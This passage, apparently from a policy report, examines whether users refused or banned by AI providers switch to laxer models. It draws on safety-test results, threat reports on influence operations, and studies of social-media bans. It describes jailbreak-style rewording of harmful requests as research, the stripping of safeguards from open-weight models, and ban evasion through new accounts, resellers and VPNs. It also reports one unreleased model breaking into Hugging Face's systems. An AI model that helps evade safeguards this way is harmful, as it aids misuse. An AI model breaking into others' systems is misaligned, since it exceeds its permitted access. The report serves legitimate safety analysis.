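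When people have to keep the same name, a simple rule can sustain full cooperation. Under this rule, everyone cooperates with newcomers and with people who have followed the rule, and cheats anyone who broke it in the previous round. The rule fails when people can change names, because a cheater can take a new name and be treated as a newcomer.

Friedman and Resnick's remedy is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have built up a reputation. This discourages people from abandoning a name, but it also penalises honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick proved that if a few players are malicious, or people occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement can achieve substantially more cooperation. They also considered an entry fee, which would let people trust newcomers but shut out some who couldn't justify the cost.

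An AI provider could limit new accounts to less capable models or fewer requests. These limits would make switching harder, and a competition authority might reasonably see them as an obstacle to honest customers. An identity check burdens honest users less, but its results normally stay with one company.

Even a single company can fail to recognise someone it has banned. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described one such case in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025, OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. An automated system had flagged the account and staff had reviewed it, but the company did not alert the police because it saw no sign of credible and imminent planning. The attack, on February 10, 2026, left eight people dead, DW reported. OpenAI had a system for catching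 banned users who came back, but it discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

O'Leary doesn't say what the attacker did with the second account, so we can't conclude from this case that a better ban would have prevented the shooting. But the case does suggest that a ban may achieve little even when the company that imposed it has all the records. Another provider would have had only the new conversations.

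### When a strict rule costs customers

A provider can also respond to easier switching by changing its own rules. For a company that weighs the costs and benefits, a strict rule has some value of its own, V. This covers benefits other than sales, such as avoided lawsuits, good relations with regulators, and harm that the company's leaders want to prevent for its own sake. The rule also attracts some revenue, R₁, from customers who want a careful provider, and drives away some revenue, R₂, from customers who find it a nuisance. The rule survives if:

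V + R₁ > R₂

Easier switching raises both R₁ and R₂, because customers who like the rule can arrive more easily and customers who dislike it can leave more easily. Suppose V is $2 million a year. Other companies' customers worth $3 million a year would prefer A's strict rule, and A's customers worth $8 million a year would prefer a laxer one. If 30% of each group can realistically move, the rule attracts $0.9 million and drives away $2.4 million, and V more than covers the difference. If 50% can move, the rule attracts $1.5 million and drives away $4 million, and A does better financially without it. A breaks even on the rule at 40%. If the customers who prefer the strict rule were worth more than those who prefer a laxer one, easier switching would strengthen the case for keeping it.

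So it matters which customers can switch more easily. Williams and colleagues note that a company known for safety may earn a "trust premium" from customers, business partners and recruits. Business customers are likely to pay it, since an embarrassing answer from a chatbot reflects on them too, but they also have the most to rebuild when they switch. A law that made switching easier for them could therefore benefit a strict provider. But the same customers may object to particular rules. For example, a bank may welcome a ban on fraud but dislike having its prompts stored.

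When most customers prefer leniency, competition can weaken enforcement, as it did in vehicle testing in New York State. Private garages there test cars' exhaust emissions on the state's behalf, and few drivers want to fail. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. New garages responded to competition with more leniency than established ones did. Garages whose customers were less likely to leave were less likely to become lenient when competition increased, which suggests that switching costs can limit the effect.

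The comparison with garages has limits. Bennett and colleagues argue that garages face the most pressure to be lenient where they can't compete on price, but AI companies constantly compete on both price and quality. Few drivers would choose a garage for its strictness, so R₁ was close to zero, whereas some AI customers do want a careful provider. Thanassoulis (2022) also showed in a theoretical model that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising. An AI company might specialise in selling to schools or hospitals and keep strict rules, while others seek customers who want fewer restrictions.

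Displacement can also reduce V. If a company values a rule for the harm it prevents, and most of that harm now happens through a competitor, the rule is worth less to it. Some companies have written this reasoning into their policies for the most severe risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that when similarly capable models have few safeguards, releasing Google's own model probably adds little risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It would also have to remain more protective than the competitor.

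*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that measuring risk against competitors could allow companies to weaken their standards together, either quickly, if one careless company sets a new baseline, or slowly, through many reductions that each look harmless. OpenAI's promise to keep its standards above the competitor's would limit how far it could follow, but that limit would fall whenever the competitor relaxed its own standards. The promise may also not last in its current form. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

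## How lax and how capable are the alternatives?

Switching models helps a user who has been refused only if another model will attempt the task and can do it well. Published policies, safety tests and capability comparisons each provide partial evidence of whether such a model exists.

### What the written policies allow

Providers' written policies differed widely in 2024. Klyman counted 69 restrictions in Anthropic's policy but only 15 in Reka's, a smaller American developer. Of the 30 policies Klyman reviewed, nine restricted political content, eight medical advice and seven surveillance. These counts probably exaggerate the gaps, because Klyman recorded a restriction only where a policy named it in nearly identical words. If a developer banned all illegal activity without mentioning weapons, Klyman would have recorded no rule on weapons.

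Today's policies differ more on sexual content than on weapons, as the rules for Claude and Grok show. Someone who moves from Claude to Grok for an erotic story is using Grok as its maker intended. Whether the switch undermines Anthropic's enforcement depends on whether the story does any harm, and Anthropic's rule may have more to do with the kind of product it wants to sell than with preventing harm.

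A written ban also doesn't show that anyone enforces it. Hugging Face prohibits sexual images of real people made without their consent, but MLex's *Hugging Face lacks moderation of non-consensual AI sexual content, report finds* (2026) says the platform has no tools to prevent them. The report it covers, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), tested the models behind the site's most prominent image-editing apps. Researchers gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a single plain request to undress them. Seven of the top nine models complied. These apps run on the website, so users don't need a powerful computer or technical skill.

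### What models refuse in tests

The most detailed recent tests of misuse concern terrorism. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published a pilot test of 27 models in July 2026. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on the pilot published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that 23 of the models were open-weight and four were closed, meaning available only through a company's service. The testers graded nearly 2,500 responses, about 90 per model. Each prompt was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. Some prompts stated a harmful purpose, some gave no purpose, and some claimed that the user was a researcher.

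The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the content. To judge usefulness, the testers ran equivalent web searches and compared each answer with what a competent person could have found in a similar time. About a third of responses (32%, according to DW) gave more help than that. Models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose, but with 42% when those requests were reworded as research.

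Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that safety varied widely between models. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with MiniMax from China close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom, just above or among two models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. Both Mistral and Falcon's developer had published usage policies by 2024, so having a policy evidently didn't determine how a model would behave. Whether a model was open or closed didn't determine this either, at least while its original safeguards were in place. Responses also varied by topic, with models refusing about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms.

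In October the organisation published results for more than 130 models, and three in five failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), a model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100, or if it answered even one question about a mass-casualty subject fully and specifically. This is a demanding standard, since a model that gave complete answers to just 1% of such requests would have an 87% chance of failing a test with 200 of them, assuming its answers were independent. A strict standard makes sense for a determined attacker, who can keep asking, but a casual user who tried the same model once would almost always get a refusal.

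The three-in-five figure includes models with their safeguards removed, all of which failed, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). It therefore isn't the failure rate of mainstream products, and the rate among the remaining models must have been lower. The researchers found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups had used the tested models, apart from one extremist chatbot.

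Mainstream chatbots did poorly in a different test. In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined more than 700 responses to users who appeared to be planning violence. Euronews (2026) reported that most of the chatbots usually failed to block requests for operational details, even from users who had said they were minors. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, and Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. A teenager who switched from Claude to another chatbot in the test would usually have found it more willing to help.

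These tests mostly used plain requests, much like those a casual rule-breaker would make. Skilled attackers do better. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that they could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the cost of reliably defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models.

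The average across models can understate how much help a misuser will get. If blocked users picked another model at random from the July pilot, about 68% of their requests would get no useful help. But a user who knows which model is laxest will choose it, and the two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Safety rankings can help misusers find the laxest models, although they also help customers who want a safer one.

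Child safety shows that second use, since easy switching lets some customers move to safer providers. KORA's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* introduced results from a free, open-source benchmark in which one AI model plays a child and another grades the tested model's responses. A later version tests finished apps in their default settings, with four conversations on each of 26 risks. Pebble, which tested its product this way, told KORA that the results had led it to change model providers. Skolon, an education company, is adding the scores to the menu where its users choose a model.

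The scores can't show how a particular child will fare. KORA's *We evaluated the AI apps kids use* acknowledges that a simulated child may not talk like a real one, and that short conversations miss emotional attachment that builds over weeks. The tests also covered only English-language use in the United States. Still, a company can rerun the benchmark after changing models, which makes it more useful than a written policy for choosing a provider.

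### Why open-weight models are the limiting case

A lax company can still tighten enforcement later by retraining its model, adding a filter, or closing the accounts of users it once tolerated. None of this works on an open-weight model running on the user's own computer, because there is no account to close, the developer doesn't see the prompts, and it can't recall copies already downloaded.

Free public tools can strip out the model's refusals, the one safeguard left. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, dropped from 97 to about 3 out of 100 on Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark after someone removed its safeguards. Users don't have to do this themselves, because others share the modified models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July Hugging Face was hosting more than 6,500 models tagged as having no safeguards. In late September,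 Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories advertising such models. The two counts probably used different search terms, and some repositories may hold the same model, so the difference between them isn't a reliable measure of growth.

Someone who wants a forbidden answer can therefore always find a model that will attempt it, but the model may not be capable of answering well. Removing safeguards sometimes damages a model's performance. A small model such as Llama 3.1 8B runs on an ordinary home computer, but it dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current leading models. It may answer a question about weapons incorrectly, and *Guardrails Under Test* itself says that confident nonsense doesn't help an attacker.

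The most capable open-weight models are limited instead by their size. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026. At 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model), it is too large to run on a home computer. *Guardrails Under Test* calls this a logistical barrier that would disappear if somebody with enough servers offered the public a version without safeguards. Such a host could ban users, but it would have little reason to. For a person with only a laptop, the best available model without safeguards may be far less capable than the best open-weight model, unless somebody hosts a better one.

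### How far behind they are

The best open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* put the gap at less than a year. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Raschka used general benchmark scores, which may not reflect skill at any particular crime. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

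A gap of several months in capability can make a large practical difference. British and American government testers measured how far models could get through a 32-step cyberattack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop working exploits, so the testers could measure its abilities without removing the safeguards. An attacker relying on Kimi K3 alone would have fallen well short of the end, though a skilled one might have completed the remaining steps by hand.

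### What a refusal buys

Suppose a new closed model is the first that can find a certain kind of software flaw, and its provider refuses to help attackers do so. The attackers have to wait until an open-weight model catches up and somebody removes any safeguards it has. Meanwhile, defenders the provider has vetted can use the closed model to find and fix the flaws.

Suppose there are 1,000 such flaws and defenders fix 15% of the remaining ones each month. After three months, 614 are left for attackers to exploit. After six and a half months, the middle of Epoch AI's range, 348 are left. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a delay of a few months matters if defenders use it to fix flaws. If they fix none, attackers can still exploit all 1,000.

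The delay is less useful against harms that defenders can't do much to prevent. If criminals would use a new capability at a steady rate for three years, a three-month delay prevents about 8% of the harm, and a delay of six and a half months about 18%. For older capabilities, the delay has already ended. Open-weight models have been able to write convincing phishing emails for years, so a provider that refuses to write one today stops only people who can't find another model or won't bother to look.

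However, new capabilities keep arriving. If strict providers refuse each one to attackers as it appears, attackers stay some months behind for as long as the alternatives lag behind the strict providers' models. A faster open-weight release or the theft of a closed model's weights would shorten that delay.

All of this assumes that every closed provider with the new capability refuses to share it. If one has weak safeguards, the attacker can switch to its model, and the delay falls to zero. FAR.AI's results suggest this is a real possibility, since the four models it compared were all among the leaders. For the newest capabilities, a lax closed provider may therefore undermine a strict one more than open-weight models do. Weak safeguards at a closed provider are also easier to fix, because the provider can strengthen them for all users at once.

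The value of a delay also depends on how much the models help. Tech Against Terrorism judged that a third of answers went beyond what a web search could provide. The study of fraud and cybercrime described earlier, however, found that even the most helpful models rarely improved on basic information from the internet. The two studies covered different crimes and models, so both could be right. If the fraud result holds more widely, refusals cause little delay where it applies, but blocked users also gain little by switching.

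### Could restricting access make things worse?

Some researchers argue that restricting AI models can reduce safety by pushing people toward unmonitored use. Gomes (2026) makes this case about limits on open-weight models in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Many countries lack the computing power to train an advanced model. If they can't download one either, Gomes expects them to rely more on foreign cloud companies, turn to providers outside Western regulation, or use unapproved tools. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI, and people might not do any less harm.

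Gomes supports the argument with two examples. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited. In both examples people got around a restriction, but neither shows that total harm increased. The chip controls may still have reduced the number of chips that reached their buyers, and most employees who use a banned chatbot probably just want to finish their work faster.

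The argument also applies more strongly to bans than to refusals. A refusal leaves the user's account open, so the provider can still notice if they keep asking about the same attack. Once banned, the user may continue on a model with its safeguards removed, where nobody can monitor them. This is a reason to prefer refusals where monitoring could lead to useful action, such as a warning to the police. It isn't a reason to supply the dangerous answer, because monitoring someone doesn't prevent harmful instructions from working.

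Gomes's argument is stronger for legitimate users. Klyman warns that strict enforcement can keep researchers out and block beneficial uses. If every closed provider refuses a security researcher, the researcher has a good reason to download a model stripped of its safeguards, and the providers lose a customer without preventing any harm. Gomes accepts that restrictions can keep more activity visible if people have a supervised alternative, such as affordable access to a monitored cloud service. OpenAI's and Anthropic's vetted programmes for cybersecurity work roughly this way, although they help only people who can pass the checks.

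*Guardrails Under Test* responds to the wider case for openness without opposing the release of open-weight models, which it values for their cost and privacy, and because they let countries run AI under their own laws. It recommends testing before release whether people can easily remove a model's safeguards, and placing duties on companies that host models for others. Hugging Face said in response to the October report that some of its recommendations, which included restrictions on distributing modified models, could undermine open research. Such restrictions couldn't recall existing copies, but they could make models stripped of safeguards harder for a casual user to find. Preventing removal would require safeguards that nobody can take out without ruining the model, and no open-weight developer has publicly shown a convincing way to build them.

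## Do people who are refused or banned move to another model?

Blocked users can find laxer models, but it is harder to tell how often they look for one. Most of the direct evidence comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse they have found and the accounts they closed over it. The reports mainly cover organised groups, such as scam centres and covert influence operations (campaigns to sway public opinion that hide who is behind them). Many of these groups used several models or came back after a ban. It is rarely possible to tell whether a refusal or ban caused anyone to switch.

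### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan already had six parts, including attacks on her position on immigration, accusations of far-right leanings, and positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

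ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped writing to it for a while. At the end of October the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign. The report broadly followed the plan but left out Inner Mongolia, and in it the user claimed that the operation had launched a set of hashtags. OpenAI's investigators found a small number of posts with one of those hashtags on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, dating from late October, alongside memes about Takaichi. The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The campaign therefore seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT's help in planning it.

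It is much less clear that another model replaced ChatGPT. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so somebody probably used an image model, but the user had asked ChatGPT for planning advice, not cartoons. For the planning, they may have tried another chatbot, asked a colleague, or used the draft unchanged.

The user's other status reports described wide use of locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. According to one, teams in the user's province had experimented with the open-weight language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this and does not connect these models to the refusal. A Chinese police unit would have other reasons to run models locally, such as secrecy and OpenAI's ban on access from China.

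OpenAI learned about the campaign only because the user came back. Otherwise it would have had a record of just a harmful request and a successful refusal. The account was still open at the end of October, which somewhat supports the argument that a provider can keep seeing what a misuser does if it refuses their requests instead of banning them.

The campaign reached very few people. By November 28, no version of its video on one YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most popular meme OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108. OpenAI says it probably saw only part of the activity. According to the user, social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

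Campaigns that did use ChatGPT also did badly, so we shouldn't credit the refusal for this campaign's poor results. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two Chinese campaigns that used ChatGPT to write comments and make images. Most of their posts got little or no visible response.

A Russian operation in the February report suggests why. ChatGPT wrote seven posts for it from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. If reach depends this heavily on who posts, refusing to write propaganda prevents little harm, and an operation that switches to another model does little more harm as a result. Social media companies probably prevent more harm by removing fake accounts, and switching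 AI models doesn't help anyone avoid that.

### Using several models at once

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) said that the company was increasingly finding groups that appeared to use several models. One set of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware, and asked it to research what more they could automate with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead or which model they used. But they asked about DeepSeek while they still had access to ChatGPT, so a ban had not prompted their interest in it.

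The closest case to a move between providers is the operation OpenAI called "A2Z", which it disrupted in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation that had used Claude, and the details it published helped OpenAI link that operation to the same actor. The group may have turned to Claude after losing ChatGPT, but the order of events fits equally well with a group that had used both from the beginning, or that switched because it preferred Claude's writing. OpenAI calls the case a striking example of how such actors can "hop between models" but doesn't explain why this one did.

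If the group switched after a ban, it moved to one of the stricter providers. Claude refused more often than most models in the terrorism and violence tests described earlier. The group may have cared more about output quality than about the rules, or expected its requests to look ordinary to any provider.

The two Chinese campaigns from June 2026 are harder to explain if misusers simply look for the laxest model. Their operators could have used Chinese open-weight models, which nobody would have monitored. Instead they used virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location, to reach ChatGPT from a country where OpenAI doesn't offer it. One of the campaigns used ChatGPT to criticise the building of American data centres. OpenAI found it ironic that the operators had used American AI to criticise American AI, and said it could not know why they had done so.

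In that campaign, ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. OpenAI doesn't say whether the operators then tried another model, but they kept using ChatGPT for other work, including comments, edited images and reports for their superiors. A group can evidently tolerate some refusals if the model is useful enough for its other work.

The October 2025 report has a similar example from cybercrime. ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's plainly malicious requests, but the developer kept using it for programming help that looked harmless by itself. Working this way reduces how much of the activity the provider blocks, but doesn't involve switching to another model. A provider could find such a user by monitoring their account, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI saw no evidence that the developer had gained abilities unavailable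 from public sources.

### Coming back to the same provider

Some groups respond to a ban by opening new accounts. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted a Russian operation it called "Stop News", apparently run by a marketing company. A year later it reported banning a new set of ChatGPT accounts that were making content for the same operation. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* lists another returning influence operation, STORM-2035. OpenAI says that scam centres also very often try to restart, and that they change some of their habits, probably to avoid detection.

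Stop News also changed its tools, making far fewer images with ChatGPT than before and using other companies' AI to produce news-style videos for YouTube and TikTok. ChatGPT wrote scripts for some of the videos, and also prompts that the operators apparently meant to paste into another model. OpenAI couldn't identify the video service. The operators may have turned to video because OpenAI and Meta had exposed their images, or because video suits TikTok. Either way, they kept using ChatGPT after OpenAI banned them and added other providers.

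Organised groups can open new accounts in very large numbers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), released in September, covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic alleges that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, with a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic says they did this for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

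Distilling Claude, which means training another model to copy it, requires Claude's own answers, so a more lenient competitor is no substitute. Distillation is therefore a poor guide to how a fraudster would behave, but it shows that closing individual accounts may not keep out a well-funded group. Laws that make it easier to switch providers don't affect this problem, because the group wants to keep using Claude.

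### Cheap open models and resold access

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on November 24, 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". This is the most recent official evidence on where attackers get their AI.

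A reseller passes its customers' requests to a commercial model without the provider's permission, through its own account or a stolen one. The provider sees that account and not the person behind the request, so someone it has banned could buy access to the same model again, as well as switch to another provider's model. The provider still has some control over a reseller's customers, unlike people who run an open-weight model. It can apply its refusals and filters to their requests and close the reseller's account, though it may not learn who the customers were.

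The NCSC's finding is consistent with displacement but doesn't establish it, because the agency didn't say that a mainstream provider had first refused or banned these attackers. Price alone may explain their choice, since automated tools send models a great many requests. The agency also said that the tools offered only capabilities a typical attacker could already obtain, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

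Some of the alternatives sold to criminals actually run on mainstream models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, covered the last three months of 2025. TechAfrica News (2026), summarising its findings, described an underground service that claimed to have its own AI but relied on commercial models. It also described a black market in AI access, supplied partly by exposed API keys. Google disabled accounts in response.

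When someone pays for a service built on the big providers' models, those providers can still filter the requests and cut the service off. The purchase therefore moves less harm beyond their reach than it appears to, though the buyer may believe they have escaped the providers' rules. Demand for access is probably growing. In the May edition of its threat tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had moved from early experiments with generative AI to industrial-scale use.

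### What threat reports leave out

Threat reports include only cases that investigators detected, understood and chose to publish, so they miss people who give up after a refusal and people who move to another provider and never get caught. For instance, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It selected these from the accounts it had banned because it had enough detail to assess the attackers' methods. Someone who left after a single refusal would be unlikely to provide that much detail.

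This selection can make returning look more common than moving even when it isn't, because a provider can easily compare a new account with its own records but can rarely compare it with a competitor's. As an invented example, suppose providers ban 100 groups, of which 60 give up, 30 move to another provider and 10 return to the one that banned them. The original providers catch all 10 that return. Other providers catch 10 of the 30 that moved, and someone recognises five of those as previously banned. Published reports would then describe ten returns and five moves, although moves were three times as common, and would leave out the 60 groups that gave up.

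Companies also choose which cases to publicise, and OpenAI uses its reports to argue for what it calls democratic AI. Chinese and Russian groups may feature prominently partly because such cases support that argument, and partly because of the amount of misuse in those countries.

Even when investigators know that an operation continued after a ban, they may not know what replaced the model. Sometimes the operators replace it with something other than AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a false think tank that operators in Russia used ChatGPT to promote. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the think tank's website were copied from elsewhere. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described another Russian front, which hired people in Latin America. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian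 and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that these people appear to have done original research in good faith, without knowing whom they worked for.

Both groups could have kept publishing most of their material without a chatbot. If a group that loses its ChatGPT accounts falls back on copying and hired labour, the harm continues, but stricter rules at other AI companies won't stop it. Counting every surviving operation as a move to another model would therefore exaggerate how much a common rule for AI providers could achieve.

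To show that a block caused a move, an investigator would need a refusal at one provider, a similar request at another soon afterwards, and good evidence that the same person made both. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to compare records to find this pattern. The police might find it on a suspect's computer. A model gateway could detect it among its own customers if it excluded requests it had rerouted automatically.

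### Whether portability tools played a part

OpenAI doesn't mention an export tool, an import tool or a legal right to data portability in its accounts of the Japan campaign, Stop News or A2Z. Google's import tool launched in March 2026, too late for any of these cases. The groups also had little to transfer. The plan in the Japan case was short enough to paste into a chat, and the Stop News operators moved their work between models by copying text.

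OpenAI's February report describes a scam operation that had more to lose from a ban. It was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month in Indonesia, using ordinary ChatGPT accounts and an automated chatbot built on OpenAI's API. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts and the API customer but doesn't say what the scammers did next. To continue elsewhere, they would have had to connect the chatbot to a new model and test it again.

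Compatible API formats or a gateway would have made that easier. A consumer's right to download their chats would have mattered less, because the operators could keep their own copies of the chatbot's instructions and their notes on victims. If easier switching helped groups like this one, it would probably be through the tools that honest developers use to change models. Companies built those tools for commercial reasons before any law required them to.

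None of these reports documents a case in which a portability law helped a banned group continue its activity. This is only weak evidence that such laws are safe, because import tools are new, the groups in the reports were unusually determined, and an investigator at the old provider might not notice an export or think it worth reporting.

### Ordinary users after a refusal

Threat reports contain almost nothing about the people whose behaviour a switching law would change most. Threat investigators don't look into students whose chatbot declines to write an essay, and they usually don't look into adults who want an erotic story. The survey described earlier measured how many models people use but not what they do after a refusal.

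A provider can't tell from its own records whether people it refuses or bans move to another model. If a conversation ends straight after a refusal, the user may have given up, searched the web, or opened another chatbot. A better study would follow the same people, with their consent, across all the assistants they use, and record whether they soon took a refused question to another assistant. It would also need to record what people do after a poor answer to a permitted question, because some of those who switch after a refusal would have switched after any unhelpful answer. Asking people what they did would be cheaper but less reliable, especially for requests they would rather not admit to.

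In the earlier illustrative table, the amount of harm a provider prevents depends considerably on the share of blocked attempts that move elsewhere. Published threat reports can't show what that share is for casual rule-breakers.

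## What happened when people banned from one online platform moved to another?

Displacement is easier to study on social media than in AI, because most posts are public. Researchers can count what a group wrote before a ban, look for the same people on other websites, and count again. Their results range from large falls in harmful activity to no measurable fall, partly because some studies looked only at the platform that imposed the ban.

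### On the platform that imposed the ban

In 2015 the discussion site Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people and had more than 150,000 subscribers, and a racist forum with more than 20,000. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) followed 22,211 contributors to the first forum and 3,347 to the second. It matched each contributor with someone who used similar forums that Reddit had left open, and whose account had a similar age, score and number of posts, so that changes affecting the whole site would show up in both groups.

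About 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's contributors stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of matched users. For the racist forum, the figures were 19% and 16%, but 21% of its contributors deleted their accounts, compared with 13% of matched users. Contributors who stayed cut their use of hate words by 91% and 81%, relative to matched users. Many became more active in other Reddit forums, where hateful language did not rise significantly. Some opened copies such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit closed these or they died out within weeks.

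The bans worked for Reddit, but 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate also appeared on Voat, a rival site where both banned forums had successors. Chandrasekharan and colleagues concluded that Reddit had in a sense made these users "someone else's problem" and had probably not made the internet less hateful.

Facebook tried a different method, removing several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied six such removals affecting four organisations. Both researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner. They followed 26,359 people who had seen or engaged with the removed members' posts. These people had seen an average of 4.9 hateful items per day, and this fell by nearly half an item, or about a tenth. Those who had viewed the most of an organisation's content initially saw and wrote more hate after the removals, but within two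 months they were seeing and writing less than they would have without them.

Thomas and Wahedi couldn't observe other platforms, but they argue that followers would have kept writing hate on Facebook if the organisations had still been reaching them elsewhere. This argument rules out little, because a follower could read an organisation's posts on Telegram and use Facebook only for family photographs. An AI provider that judges its bans by its own logs likewise can't see what banned users do with other providers' models.

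### On the platforms people moved to

Two other Reddit communities set up their own websites, so researchers could measure activity before and after the move. r/The_Donald supported Donald Trump and was known for racist posts and conspiracy theories. r/Incels was a forum for men who called themselves involuntarily celibate, with a strong anti-feminist streak. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017 and stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in February 2020. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) used more than six million posts to compare the 120 days before each measure with the 120 days after.

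The researchers fitted one trend line to the period before the move and another to the period after, then measured the gap between the lines at the time of the move. Daily posts dropped by 55% of their earlier average for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels, and the number of newcomers also fell sharply. The study's raw totals are less encouraging.

| Community | Reddit, 120 days before | New website, 120 days after | Change |
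|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald, people posting | 80,002 | 38,510 | −52% |
| r/The_Donald, posts | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | −10% |
| r/Incels, people posting | 18,088 | 2,270 | −87% |
| r/Incels, posts | 358,000 | 411,000 | +15% |

Both sets of figures can be right, because posting on the new websites grew after the initial drop. The protests that followed the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 probably increased activity on r/The_Donald's new site. r/Incels had been growing quickly before its ban, so posting on its new site could exceed the old average and still be well below the level that continued growth would have reached. Over four months, the communities lost at least half of their people but a much smaller share of their posting.

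Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found 8,651 usernames that appeared on both r/The_Donald and its new site, and 286 that appeared on both r/Incels and its new site. These users had posted far more than average on Reddit, but they typically posted less after moving, by about 43% for r/The_Donald and 31% for r/Incels. So the communities seem to have lost casual members after the bans, and the bans don't seem to have made committed members post more.

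Moving may have made some users nastier. Among the matched users from r/The_Donald, the share of posts that an automated tool rated as toxic rose by about 32%, while the matched users from r/Incels showed no significant change. Whether r/The_Donald's move reduced the total number of toxic posts depends on which figure one uses for the fall in posting. If the 32% rise applied to the whole community, a 55% fall in posts would leave about 41% fewer toxic posts, but a 10% fall would leave about 19% more.

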